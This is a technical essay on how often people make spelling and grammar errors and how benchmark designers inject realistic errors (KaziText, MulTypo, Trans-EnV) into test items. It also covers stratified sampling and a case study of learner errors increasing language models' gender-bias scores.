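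Doubling the length of every essay from 500 to 1,000 tokens would reduce the standard error only from 0.314 to 0.307 points, while doubling the number of students would reduce it to 0.22. The native English rate of 4.7% in Náplava and colleagues' table comes from just 988 sentences, so its uncertainty depends heavily on how many students wrote them.

A large sample doesn't guarantee a representative error rate either. With 168,960 participants, the standard error of Dhakal and colleagues' 1.17% is about 0.003 percentage points. But the participants were visitors to a typing-test website, and more than half of those who started didn't finish. On phones, only 19% finished. Palin and colleagues checked a subsample of 1,475 people who matched the US population by age, gender and type of phone, and found a rate of 2.25%, close to the full sample's 2.34%. This suggests that the sample's age and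 gender balance made little difference, but it doesn't measure the error rate of people who would never take a typing test.

### What the average hides

In the computer study, the standard deviation between people was 1.43 points, which is larger than the average. Most people left few errors (90% had error rates below 2.66%), and a small number left many.

The example of the 100 students shows why this matters for a test. Suppose 80 of them have an error rate of 3.2% and the other 20 have a rate of 10.7%, so the average is still 4.7%. They all send 20-token messages, and each writer's errors fall at random. The table compares 1,000 of these messages with 1,000 from writers who all have the average rate.

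| | Everyone at 4.7% | 80 writers at 3.2%, 20 at 10.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with no errors | 382 | 438 |
| Messages with four or more errors | 13 | 35 |

A tester who applied the average error rate to everyone would generate too few clean messages and far too few with many errors. A model is probably most likely to fail on messages with many errors, so the test could miss many of its failures even though the overall error rate was right.

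Náplava and colleagues measure how much the error rate varies between sentences, and KaziText draws a new rate for each sentence from that distribution. This produces some clean sentences and some with many errors. But in a five-sentence question, these separate rates will tend to average out, whereas a careless writer is usually careless in all five sentences. For longer items, it would be more realistic to draw a rate for the writer first and then let it vary somewhat between sentences.

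### Do these rates apply to chatbot messages?

None of these people were writing to a chatbot. Participants in the typing studies could see the correct spelling, so they made mostly typos and very few learner errors. Student essays contain both kinds of error, but students have good reason to check their work.

In the two groups of native Czech speakers, the error rate is 5.8% in school essays and nearly three times as high, 15.6%, in web discussions, which suggests that the setting makes a big difference. Some of that difference may come from diacritics and capitals that people left out on purpose, and English has no diacritics to drop, so one can't simply triple the English rate. Still, people probably write less carefully to a chatbot than they do for a teacher.

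There is some evidence that people write less carefully to a chatbot than to another person. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) had a language model score users' messages for grammar on a scale of 1 to 5. Messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher than messages to chatbots. The difference is small, and the score covers sentence structure as well as correctness, so a curt but correctly spelled message like "refund status?" could score lower.

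Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly measuring how often people make errors, in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They ran an automatic grammar checker on the user messages in about 1,000 real English conversations with chatbots and reported an "error rate" of 9.17, without giving a unit. Users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, so they made about 6 errors per 100 words if 9.17 is the number of errors per conversation, or about 9 if it is a percentage of words. The lower figure seems more likely, because GPT-5.2 scored 9.91 when imitating users in the same study, and it's hard to believe that it got one word in ten wrong.

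Automatic checkers also flag correct text. *PromptSet* (2024) ran a spellchecker on a collection of prompts written by programmers and removed the obvious false alarms, such as capitalised names. It then checked 200 of the remaining 16,989 flags by hand and found that only 33 to 40% were real errors. From this it estimated that about one prompt in eight contains a typo. If Liu and colleagues' checker were right only 40% of the time, 6 errors per 100 words would become 2.4. Their checker may well be more accurate than that, since chat messages usually contain less code. But automatic checkers also miss many errors that produce real words, so the true rate could be above or below 6.

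Other error rates are per message instead of per word. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, found spelling errors in 9% of the queries that users typed freely. That would be about 1% of words if the queries were ten words long, which is close to the rate in FCE's exam answers, or about 2% if they were five words long. Error counts from search engines would be a poor substitute for chat data, because people often search with a few keywords, and only 11% of the WhatsApp queries were keyword lists.

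Ordinary phone messages are also difficult to use. Palin and colleagues cite a field study that followed 12 people for 28 days and recorded about two "uncorrected words" per session of about 34 keystrokes. At five keystrokes per word, that would be more than a quarter of all words. Many of these may be slang or names rather than errors, since Palin and colleagues also note that over 20% of the words on Twitter can be missing from a standard vocabulary.

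Nobody appears to have published an error rate for chatbot messages based on human corrections, with a stated unit and uncertainty. Two figures for native English writers are similar, at 4.7% of tokens in essays and roughly 6 flagged errors per 100 words in chats, but they come from different measures and different people, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Until someone measures the rate properly, testing at several rates, perhaps 2%, 5% and 10% of tokens, makes more sense than treating any one of them as the human rate.

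Measuring chatbot users' error rate would not take an enormous effort. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Its scrambled internet addresses would let a researcher group most messages by sender, at least roughly. If chatbot users differ from one another as much as the students in the example, correcting 150 words from each of 100 users, or 15,000 words in total, would give the rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. That is nearly as precise as the result from 50,000 tokens of essays. People who shared their data for free access may not write like other users, so a company testing its own chatbot would do better to sample its own logs.

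## Putting errors into clean text

An error profile gives the error rate and the mix of error types, but a program that adds errors to a benchmark also needs rules for which words to change and what the wrong versions look like. The program's designers can base some of these rules on corpora, but they have to decide the rest themselves. KaziText and MulTypo are both meant to produce human-like errors, but they use very different amounts of human data.

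### KaziText: errors from a measured profile

M2 files record how an annotator corrected a text, and a generator has to apply those edits in reverse. Where the annotator changed "sell" to "sells", the generator should sometimes drop the *s*.

Náplava and colleagues estimate the probabilities by counting how often errors in each of KaziText's eight classes occur and how they divide up within the class, for instance which word endings replace which. Each group of writers has a profile, a file containing these probabilities and the standard deviation of the error rate across sentences. Each profile comes in two versions, one for making test items and one for making training data.

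KaziText first scales the profile to the error rate the tester wants. For example, 11.5% of tokens in the FCE exam answers contain errors, so to get a rate of 5% from their profile, KaziText multiplies the probabilities by 5/11.5, or about 0.43. For each sentence, it draws an error rate from the scaled distribution and applies the error classes at that rate. It applies them in order from diacritics to "common other", because Náplava and colleagues wanted milder and narrower classes to come before those that include them.

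Scaling an error profile changes the error rate but keeps the mix of error types, so it assumes that people who make fewer errors make the same kinds of errors. For example, scaling the FCE profile down to 4.7% gives the text the error rate of the native English students but the error mix of learners.

Drawing a rate for each sentence can also shift the average. Náplava and colleagues don't name the shape of the distribution, which matters because an error rate can't be negative. If the average is 5% and the standard deviation is 8 points, a normal distribution would give about 27% of sentences a rate below zero. Raising those rates to zero would produce a believable number of clean sentences, but it would also raise the average to about 6.3%. A tester should therefore count the changes in the finished text and not rely on the average that was set.

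Some of those changes may not be errors. If a program turns "a baker" into "the baker", the sentence is usually still correct. *DaLA* (2025), a test of whether models recognise grammatical Danish, avoids most such cases with a hand-written function for each error type, such as confusing the pronouns *nogle* and *nogen*. An expert identified when each change would probably leave the sentence grammatical, and the functions skip those cases. The changes are therefore more likely to be real errors, but somebody has to write new rules for every language, which Náplava and colleagues wanted to avoid.

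### Tests with a label for every word

In some tests, the answer key has a label for every token. For "She bakes bread in town", the key might be pronoun, verb, noun, preposition, noun. If "bakes" becomes "baeks", it is still the second of five tokens and still a verb. But if "in town" becomes "intown", there are only four tokens for five labels. Swapping two words keeps the number of tokens the same but puts the labels on the wrong words.

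For these tests, Náplava and colleagues therefore use only KaziText's first four classes of error (diacritics, capitals, spelling, and prefixes and suffixes), which don't change the number or order of tokens. They apply the same limit to names in a name-finding test and to answers in a reading test, but the surrounding text can have errors of all eight classes.

This keeps the labels aligned, but some may still be wrong. Changing "do" to "doing" changes the verb's form, so a detailed grammatical label for "do" no longer fits. KaziText's spelling class can also produce real words, such as "brake" for "break". Bigert and colleagues had excluded such errors from their Swedish test for this reason.

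The limit also makes the error mix much less realistic for learners. Determiner, preposition, punctuation and word-order errors make up about 30% to 40% of the edits in the three English learner corpora, but the first four classes can produce few of them.

### MulTypo: typos from a keyboard model

MulTypo, the generator by Zhao and colleagues, imitates only typos and bases them on keyboard layouts instead of an annotated error corpus. The tester sets the typo rate, and MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words and rounds the result to a whole number. It then adds typos one at a time until it reaches that number or has made too many failed attempts.

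For each typo, the method draws a word, a position and an operation. A word's chance of being drawn is proportional to the square root of its length. Within the word, the first letter has a weight of 0, and the weights rise evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. The operation is an insertion 15.25% of the time, and a replacement, deletion or transposition 28.25% of the time each.

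MulTypo replaces a character only with one from the keys immediately to its left and right, so it can turn "twice" into "twicw" but not "loaves" into "loavex", because *x* is on the row below *s*. It swaps two neighboring letters only if a ten-finger typist types them with different hands. "Mornign" is possible because *n* belongs to the right hand and *g* to the left, but "tpye" for "type" is not, since the right hand types both *y* and *p*. MulTypo can also swap a word's last letter with the following space, as in the German "de rTeile" for "der Teile".

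After adding a typo to a word, MulTypo halves that word's weight, which spreads the typos over more words. It also rejects a change that would undo an earlier one.

The published software, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, differs somewhat from this description. It also allows vertical neighbours, as in "loavex", and its documentation describes an insertion as an accidental double press, whereas the paper describes hitting a neighbouring key. Two testers who both report using MulTypo at 10% may therefore have used different kinds of typos, and readers can't tell without the version and settings.

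### One sentence by hand

Zhao and colleagues illustrate MulTypo with the sentence "One of our number will carry out your instructions minutely." It has ten words, so a typo rate of 0.1 gives one typo. "One" is a number word, which MulTypo leaves alone (assuming that it ignores the capital letter). The other nine words have these chances of getting the typo:

| Word | Letters | Square root | Chance |
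|---|---|---|---|
| of | 2 | 1.41 | 7.1% |
| our, out | 3 | 1.73 | 8.7% each |
| will, your | 4 | 2.00 | 10.1% each |
| carry | 5 | 2.24 | 11.3% |
| number | 6 | 2.45 | 12.3% |
| minutely | 8 | 2.83 | 14.2% |
| instructions | 12 | 3.46 | 17.4% |

"Instructions" is six times as long as "of" but only √6, or about 2.4, times as likely to get the typo.

In the illustration, the result is "instrcutions". The *u* is the sixth letter and has a weight of 0.14. The weights of all twelve letters add up to 1.65, so the chance of drawing the *u* is about 8.5%. The right hand types *u* and the left hand types *c*, so MulTypo can swap them. The chance of getting exactly this typo is about

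0.174 × 0.085 × 0.2825 ≈ 0.0042,

or 1 in 240, if we ignore the times when MulTypo has to replace an operation that isn't possible.

If the tester had asked for a second typo, the weight of "instructions" would have fallen to 1.73, the same as that of "our". The chance of the second typo also landing in "instructions" would have been 9.6%.

### Which parts come from human data

The table shows where each generator's main settings come from.

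| Source | KaziText | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from annotated corpora | Average error rate, variation between sentences, error mix, common substitutions | None |
| Based on earlier findings about typists, with numbers chosen by the designers | None | More typos in long words and late in a word, fewer insertions, errors on the same keyboard row |
| Assumed | The eight classes and their order, the same mix at every rate | The exact square-root rule, equal shares for three operations, ten-finger typing, halving of weights |
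| Set by the tester | Rate after scaling, classes used | Typo rate |

The square-root rule gives "instructions" about 2.4 times as many typos as "of", whereas it would get about six times as many if every keystroke were equally likely to go wrong. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that longer words contain more typos, but that would be true under either rule. A tester could choose between the rules by counting typos by word length in a corpus.

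MulTypo's equal shares of each typo type are also doubtful. It makes transpositions as common as replacements, but Shah and de Melo found that transpositions were fairly rare in their Twitter data. Testers can set their own shares in the software, so anyone with measured shares can use those instead.

The rate needs checking here too. cisnlp's usage example uses a typo rate of 0.25 on a ten-word text, which should give two or three typos, but the printed output has four.

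### Other ways to generate errors

Shah and de Melo's generator goes through a text one character at a time, as a typist would. At each character, it tries the error types in random order, using the probabilities they estimated from the Twitter word pairs. Once an error occurs, the generator moves on to the next character. A multiplier for each type lets the tester change the overall error rate or make one type more common. With equal multipliers, the mix of errors stays close to that of the Twitter data.

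This gives good control over both the rate and type of errors, but the rate isn't based on how often people make typos. Every pair in the Twitter data contains a typo, so the data can't be used to estimate how often people type a word correctly. Shah and de Melo chose rates of 3.75%, 7.5% and 15% of characters. The lowest rate put errors in nearly 16% of words and is more than three times the 1.17% that Dhakal and colleagues measured on computer keyboards.

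They then ran a spellchecker on the misspelled words and usually chose its highest-ranked wrong suggestion. This imitates bad autocorrection and makes the errors hard to detect, since most are now real words. But the final errors depend heavily on the spellchecker, even though the original typos followed human error statistics.

Other programs take their statistics from whole sentences. *A Methodology for Generative Spelling Correction via Natural Spelling Errors Emulation* (2023) describes one that aligns each misspelled sentence with its correction, identifies the type and position of every error, and applies the resulting distributions to clean sentences. *Parallel Iterative Edit Models for Local Sequence Transduction* (2019) uses a simpler method for grammatical errors. It gives a sentence 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 errors with probabilities of 5%, 7%, 25%, 35% and 28%, based on a corpus of sentences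 and their corrections. That averages 2.74 errors per sentence whatever the length, so a ten-word sentence would have about 27 errors per 100 words and a thirty-word sentence about 9. This may be acceptable for the method's original purpose of training a grammar corrector, but it is a poor way to imitate a particular group of writers.

A program can also copy real misspellings from a list. Each error is then one that a person made, but only words on the list can be misspelled. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word that had an entry, so the size of their list determined the error rate. A tester can lower the rate by replacing only some of those words, but if the list covers 45% of the words in a text, a 10% error rate means misspelling 22% of the covered words and none of the others. *Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors* (2020) uses a much larger collection of 228,414 misspellings,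 half for training and development and half for testing, so that a system can't score well just by memorising the list.

Back-translation trains a translation model with corrected sentences as input and the original faulty sentences as output, so the model learns to add errors. These errors can depend on the whole sentence, which is difficult to achieve with simple probabilities. Náplava and colleagues note that back-translation may produce high-quality data but needs a lot of training examples. It also gives testers less direct control over the number and kinds of errors. A tester could generate several versions of each sentence and keep a selection with the right error rate and mix, but would have to identify and classify all the errors to make that selection.

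### Trans-EnV: rewriting by a language model

*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to rewrite benchmark questions in 38 varieties of English. Eighteen are regional dialects, and the other twenty are learner varieties, one for each combination of ten first languages and two proficiency levels.

The dialect features come from a database in which linguists rated how common 235 grammatical features are in different varieties. For learners, Lee and colleagues had the model remove constructions that were too advanced, based on a catalogue of the grammar people master at each level. They also ran an automatic grammar checker on three learner corpora to find errors significantly associated with each first language. This gave about ten features per language and level.

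GPT-4 wrote instructions for each feature, with a test of whether it could apply to a sentence and then the steps for applying it. The rewriting has three stages:

1. For learner English, a model replaces difficult words with easier ones. Up to 15% of the words may remain above the learner's level, because texts at these levels also contain some harder words. Lee and colleagues drop questions that they can't simplify enough.
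2. The model goes through the features in random order and applies each one that fits.
3. After every change, a second model checks whether the meaning is the same. If it isn't, Trans-EnV discards the change.

Each question ends up with about two features on average. Three annotators with strong grammar skills checked 150 rewrites from six models and judged 88% valid by majority vote. For the smallest model, only 14 of 25 rewrites were valid.

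Trans-EnV can produce errors that would be hard to describe as keyboard slips or word substitutions. However, the human data determine only which features belong to a variety, and Trans-EnV has no setting for how often each one should appear. If a group of learners leaves out prepositions 5% of the time, the model may still leave them out wherever it can. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a sentence becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert". Real learners make such errors, but probably not so consistently.

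Many of the changes Trans-EnV makes aren't errors, since dialect features are correct in the dialect and easier vocabulary is only a simplification. Trans-EnV is therefore useful for testing how models handle different kinds of English, but a lower score doesn't show how much of the drop came from errors alone.

### Realism and the answer key

If someone mistypes the baker's 12 loaves as 13, they still want the answer for 12, but a model can't tell that from the text and will probably answer 39 instead of 36.

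Keeping the old answer key would mark the answer 39 wrong. If errors changed the answer to 1 question in 50, even a model that read every question perfectly would lose 2 points, which is serious when the whole robustness gap may be only 3.

MulTypo does not add typos to any word that contains a digit or a common number word, so "fourteen" is protected because it contains "four". Taken literally, the rule also protects "money", "weight" and "often", which contain "one", "eight" and "ten". It does not protect "twice", "half" or "quarter", which matter just as much in arithmetic.

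Protection also concentrates the errors in the remaining words. MulTypo counts all words when it calculates the number of typos, so if a third of them are protected, a 10% typo rate means 15 typos per 100 unprotected words. Marcuzzi and colleagues leave protected spans out of the count, so the same rate gives fewer errors.

A list of protected numbers doesn't protect names. In a question about Dana and Dan, dropping the last letter of "Dana" changes whose apples are being counted. The list doesn't even prevent typos from creating new numbers. In the sentence worked by hand above, MulTypo's rules allow the *f* of "of" to swap with the following space, which turns "of our number" into "o four number".

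Zhao and colleagues allowed typos in the options of multiple-choice questions but kept the task instructions clean. Scoring usually still works because the model only has to give the letter of the right option. But if a vocabulary question offers both "causal" and "casual", one transposition can make them identical.

Trans-EnV's check of meaning is broader than a list because it can catch changes to names, numbers and anything else, but it is less predictable. Lee and colleagues had people review 200 changes that the checking model had accepted and 200 that it had rejected. About one in six of the accepted changes had altered the meaning. If each question had two changes and the mistakes were independent, about 30% of questions would contain at least one change that altered the meaning. Not all of these questions would have a different answer, but there would be far too many to ignore.

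Even a perfect check that errors preserve the meaning would make the test less realistic, because people's errors can change the meaning. Removing such errors leaves a test of how well a model handles errors in questions that are still answerable. This is probably what most testers want to measure, but it understates how often users get an answer to the wrong question. A tester who cares about that can make a separate set of items with errors in numbers and names, and report its results separately. For these items, asking the user to confirm an odd-looking number might be better than answering.

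For the main test, it makes sense to keep errors out of numbers, names and any other words that determine the answer, and then have someone solve a random sample of the altered questions without seeing the originals. If none of 200 sampled questions has a changed answer, probably fewer than 1.5% of the questions in the whole test do.

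## Stratified sampling of error types

A generator that draws errors in their natural proportions produces very few of the rare types. Wrong word order accounts for 1.82% of the corrections in the FCE exam answers, so a test with 1,000 errors in FCE's mix would include about 18 word-order errors. If word-order errors make a model fail unusually often, 18 are too few to measure the failure rate. The tester could generate 50,000 errors instead, but would have to pay for thousands of answers to questions with only minor errors, such as a missing "the".

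Stratified sampling takes less testing. The tester divides the errors into types, decides how many of each type to test, and weights each type's result by its share of the errors in real writing. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) described the same idea for surveys of people, in which the surveyor divides the population into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The statistician A. L. Bowley had considered only samples proportional to the size of each stratum, but Neyman thought this restriction unnecessary. Without it, a tester can include 200 word-order errors instead of 18.

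*Not All Errors are Equal* (2022) uses "stratified" in a different sense, to describe a way of adding up to five edits to a sentence without letting later edits overwrite earlier ones. This technique does not affect how many errors of each type a test contains.

### Error types, test items and writers

Besides error types, a tester can stratify the test items or the writers.

A tester can stratify test items by subject or difficulty. This matters even if the goal is only to compare error types, because if most preposition errors landed in hard questions, they would look more harmful than they are. The simplest way to prevent this is to make one version of every item for each error type, so that all types appear in the same questions.

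Strata of writers are usually based on their level of English. Bryant and colleagues built the Write & Improve and LOCNESS test set with roughly equal numbers of sentences from beginners (1,107), intermediate learners (1,330), advanced learners (1,010) and native speakers (1,030). This gives every level a usable sample, but few chatbots have users in those proportions. Suppose a model loses 8 points with beginners' errors, 4 with intermediate learners', 2 with advanced learners' and 1 with native speakers'. The unweighted average loss is 3.75 points. For a service whose users are 10% beginners, 20% intermediate learners, 30% advanced learners and 40% native speakers, the average should be weighted by those shares, which gives 2.6 points.

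### The weighted estimate

The mathematics is easiest when every altered item contains exactly one error. Score the error 1 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it changes nothing. Let *W*ₕ be the share of type *h* among all the errors the writers make, and *d*ₕ the average score of the tested errors of that type. The estimated loss per error is

*d* = Σ *W*ₕ *d*ₕ,

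where Σ means adding up over all types. If the tester tries *n*ₕ errors of type *h*, and their scores have a standard deviation of *s*ₕ, the variance of the estimate is

Σ *W*ₕ² *s*ₕ² / *n*ₕ,

and its square root is the standard error. The formula assumes that errors of different types go into different items. If the same items serve for several types, a tester has to work out the weighted loss for each item first and measure how much that varies.

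The formula squares the weights, so a rare error type adds little to the uncertainty of the total even when the tester has measured it badly.

There are three standard ways to divide *n* errors among the types:

- *Proportional allocation* gives each type its natural share, *n*ₕ = *n* *W*ₕ.
- *Equal allocation* gives every type the same number.
- *Neyman allocation* makes *n*ₕ proportional to *W*ₕ *s*ₕ, so common types and types with unpredictable effects get more. This gives the total the smallest possible standard error.

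Take the word-order errors again, and suppose that each one costs the model a right answer 30% of the time, while other errors do so 2% of the time. The true loss per error is 0.0182 × 30% + 0.9818 × 2%, or about 2.5%. Word-order errors are under 2% of the errors but cause more than a fifth of the losses. Here is what a tester gets from 1,000 errors:

| Allocation | Word-order errors | Other errors | Standard error of the total | Standard error for word order |
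|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 18 | about 982 | 0.49 points | about 11 points |
| Proportional | 18 | 982 | 0.48 | 11 |
| Neyman | 57 | 943 | 0.46 | 6.1 |
| Compromise | 200 | 800 | 0.49 | 3.2 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.62 | 2.0 |

With 18 word-order errors, the 95% interval for their effect runs from about 9% to 51%, so the tester would learn little more than that these errors do some harm. With 200, the interval shrinks to between 24% and 36%, and the estimate of the total loss is as precise as under simple random sampling. Equal allocation measures the effect of word order most precisely but makes the estimate of the total noticeably less precise. A tester who uses it and forgets the weights would also greatly overestimate the total, since the plain average of 30% and 2% is 16%, more than six times the true loss.

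Neyman allocation improves the total only slightly in this example, and the gains in practice also seem modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared several allocations on a benchmark of exam-style questions, stratifying by test item instead of error type. Compared with simple random sampling, equal and proportional allocation each reduced squared error by about 9%, and approximate Neyman allocation reduced it by about 16%, roughly the same improvement as adding 20% more questions. The stronger reason to stratify by error type is to get a usable result for each type.

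Neyman allocation also requires the standard deviations before the test begins. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) suggests the conservative choice of assuming they are all equal, which gives proportional allocation again. Alternatively, a tester can estimate them from early results and adjust the allocation as the test proceeds, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an algorithm for doing so. However, small early samples can be misleading. If a type causes a loss 5% of the time, 20 trial errors will show no loss about 36% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and a tester who followed the formula literally would stop testing that type.

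The formula can also give a sample size larger than the stratum. With generated errors, the limit is the number of places where an error of that type can go. For example, a text with three verbs can contain at most three wrong verbs.

### A case study: learner errors and social bias

Marcuzzi and colleagues tested whether models rely more on stereotypes when a question contains a learner's mistakes. They tested determiner, preposition, verb and spelling errors one type at a time and then all together, so readers can check whether a weighted average of the single-type results predicts the effect of the mixture.

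They used three benchmarks. In WinoBias, the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The CEO went to the tailor because she needed a new suit." This sentence contradicts the stereotype that a CEO is a man, and a second version with "he" matches it. The bias score is the accuracy on sentences that match the stereotype minus the accuracy on those that contradict it. BBQ has questions that can't be answered from the text, such as which of two latecomers to a meeting, a man and a woman, was the secretary. Its score is the number of stereotypical answers minus the number of anti-stereotypical ones, divided by their total. In DiscrimEvalGen, the model must give an advantage to one of two people, and the score is calculated the same way from choices of the historically disadvantaged and advantaged groups. All three scores run from −100 to 100, with 0 for no bias.

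A program labelled each word's part of speech so that the generator could choose suitable words to change. The generator divided verb errors among tense, form and agreement in the proportions found in Write & Improve. Half of the spelling errors were other real words and half were non-words. The generator never changed a word twice, and it did not change mentions of people, the WinoBias pronouns, the questions or the answer options.

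#### How they set the error rate

Marcuzzi and colleagues aimed for error rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30% of the unprotected tokens. They divided each rate among the four types in proportion to their shares in FCE, so the 10% condition had about 2.5 determiner errors, 2.6 preposition errors, 2.6 verb errors and 2.2 spelling errors per 100 tokens.

A generator can't set such a rate directly, because it can put a preposition error only where the grammar allows one. It can instead control the fraction of suitable tokens it changes. Marcuzzi and colleagues found the right fraction by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Suppose the target is 10% and changing half of the suitable tokens gives a rate of 14%. The program then tries a quarter and gets 7%, so it tries the midpoint, 37.5%, and gets 10.4%. The search would stop there, because they accepted any average within one percentage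 point of the target. For the mixture, they scaled all four fractions up or down together.

Some targets were out of reach. Even with every suitable verb changed, verb errors couldn't reach 30% in BBQ or 20% in DiscrimEvalGen.

The calibration sets the average error rate over a whole benchmark, so a single short sentence may have no errors or several. It also makes the four error types more common than they are in FCE, where they account for only 43% of the corrections. Because these types make up the whole 10% error rate, each appears about 2.3 times as often as it would in FCE writers' text with the same overall rate. Matching those writers more closely would mean using the four types at a rate of 4.3% and other errors, such as punctuation, for the remaining 5.7%.

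The two versions of a WinoBias sentence received the same errors. Otherwise one version might have had a harmless typo and the other a badly misplaced preposition, and the difference in accuracy would have reflected the errors as well as the stereotype.

#### What they found

They ran five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Each model answered every item ten times, five times with the options in one order and five in the other. The table shows gender-bias scores averaged over the five models.

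| Error rate | WinoBias | BBQ | DiscrimEvalGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| 5% | 17.0 | 12.5 | 17.0 |
| 10% | 18.5 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| 30% | 21.7 | 18.3 | 19.2 |

The rise is clearest on WinoBias, where it was statistically significant at the higher error rates. On BBQ it was mostly significant at error rates of 20% and above, and on DiscrimEvalGen only at 30%. Results for race and religion were weaker, and some models moved in the opposite direction. In DiscrimEvalGen the models already favoured women on clean text, so the errors mostly strengthened an existing preference for the disadvantaged group.

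Most of the rise on WinoBias comes at error rates above roughly 10%, the average for FCE and Write & Improve. The score rose by 0.3 points at a 5% error rate and by 1.8 points at 10%.

On WinoBias, errors lowered accuracy much more on sentences that contradict the stereotype than on those that agree with it. At 30%, the models lost 9.8 points on the first group and 4.8 on the second. If errors had simply made the models guess between two options, accuracy would have dropped more on the sentences that agree with the stereotype, because it started at 93% there and 77% on the others. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that models rely on the stereotype when errors obscure the structure of a sentence. Mistral, for instance, correctly took "him" to be the housekeeper in "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him." With errors added, it chose the carpenter in 8 of 10 answers and once explained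 that housekeepers are typically female.

The same errors reduced accuracy less on two tasks where no stereotype points to a wrong answer. At 30%, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 4.6 points on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and by 0 to 4.6 points on BBQ questions about gender, race and religion whose text states the answer.

The location of the errors also mattered. On WinoBias, errors in the instructions alone had almost no effect. With 30% errors in both the instructions and the test item, the score rose by 4.0 points, compared with 5.0 when only the item had errors. The researchers suggest that with errors in both, models also fail more often on the sentences that agree with the stereotype, which narrows the gap.

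#### Training on text with errors

If poor comprehension causes the extra bias, training on text with errors should reduce it. To test this, Marcuzzi and colleagues further trained two copies of Llama on 8,978 examples from WinoGrande, a similar pronoun task, after removing every item with a gendered word or a WinoBias occupation. They gave one copy clean questions and the other the same questions with errors, and trained both on the same answers.

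| Change in bias from 0% to 30% errors | WinoBias | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | +5.2 | +7.9 |
| Trained on clean questions | +6.5 | +13.9 |
| Trained on questions with errors | +3.0 | −4.0 |

On BBQ, the model trained with errors was more biased than the original on clean questions (23.0 compared with 17.3), which makes the result look better than it is. With 30% errors, however, it was significantly less biased than the original (19.0 compared with 25.2). The benefit didn't carry over to MMLU.

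This result comes from one model, and the same generator produced the training and test errors, so Llama may have learned the generator's error patterns rather than those of real learners. That would match Belinkov and Bisk's translation system, which learned to handle artificial keyboard typos without getting better at natural errors. Marcuzzi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check how realistic their errors were, either with human judges or against text by second-language writers. They also note that their rules leave out word-order mistakes and many constructions carried over from a first language, that the benchmarks are built from templates, and that limited resources kept them to open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters.

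### Adding up the results for single types

The single-type tests at 30% gave these averages on WinoBias. The bottom two rows compare the result predicted from those tests with the mixture's actual result.

| Error type | Share of the four types in FCE | Accuracy lost, stereotype fits | Accuracy lost, stereotype contradicted | Rise in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 25.3% | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
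| Preposition | 26.1% | 4.1 | 12.4 | 8.2 |
| Verb | 26.3% | 3.5 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Spelling | 22.3% | 2.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Weighted average (arithmetic) | | 3.0 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Mixture (measured) | | 4.8 | 9.8 | 5.0 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues measured everything except the weighted averages, which are simple arithmetic on their figures. For the rise in bias, the sum is

0.253 × 1.9 + 0.261 × 8.2 + 0.263 × 4.4 + 0.223 × 4.3 ≈ 4.7.

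The predicted 4.7 is close to the measured 5.0 because two errors almost cancel. The bias score is a difference between two accuracies, and the weighted averages underestimate the loss in both, by 1.8 points where the stereotype fits and 2.0 where it doesn't. A tester interested in accuracy would have predicted a loss of 7.8 points on the harder sentences and found 9.8.

Better weights wouldn't solve the problem. In the column for sentences that fit the stereotype, the mixture lowered the score by 4.8 points, while even the worst single type lowered it by only 4.1. A weighted average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so no choice of weights would give 4.8.

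One possible reason is that different errors make each other worse. A reader who sees a wrong preposition can often work out the meaning from the verb, but not if the verb is wrong too. If a text has only preposition errors, its verbs are intact however many errors there are.

Averaging the single-type results also fails to account for how the damage grows with the error rate. Preposition errors alone raised the bias score by 0.3 points at 5%, 1.9 at 10%, 5.0 at 20% and 8.2 at 30%. In the 30% mixture they make up only about 7.8% of tokens, and linear interpolation between the 5% and 10% results gives an effect of about 1.2 points at that rate. The weighted average instead uses 0.261 × 8.2, or 2.1 points. Interpolating the same way for all four types gives a total of about 3.2 points, well below the 5.0 measured for the mixture. So the errors seem to do considerably more harm together than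 they would separately.

These are small differences between averages, and Marcuzzi and colleagues don't give standard errors for them, so chance may account for some of the mismatch. But the measured rise in bias is larger than the FCE-weighted rise at three of the four error rates. The measured rises are 0.3, 1.8, 3.3 and 5.0 points, compared with FCE-weighted rises of 0.3, 1.3, 2.8 and 4.7. These comparisons share the same items and models, so they aren't independent.

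A tester who wants to know how a group's errors affect a model should therefore test the mixture itself. Single-type results are better for explaining which error types cause the damage and for estimating how another group's errors would affect the model.

### Reweighting to another group of writers

A tester can estimate the effect for another group by keeping the single-type results and changing the weights. With the shares from NUCLE, the student essays from Singapore, the predicted rise in bias at 30% is about 4.1 points instead of 4.7. With the shares from Write & Improve, it is about 4.6. These figures are also calculated from the single-type results, and nobody has run the corresponding mixtures.

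The predictions are close even though spelling errors make up 22% of the four types in FCE and less than 1% in NUCLE. Spelling errors do about average harm on this benchmark, at 4.3 points, so removing them changes little. The predicted harm is lower for NUCLE mainly because it has many determiner errors, which do the least harm, and a smaller share of preposition errors, which do the most. The same change of weights would matter far more on a benchmark where spelling errors were the most harmful type.

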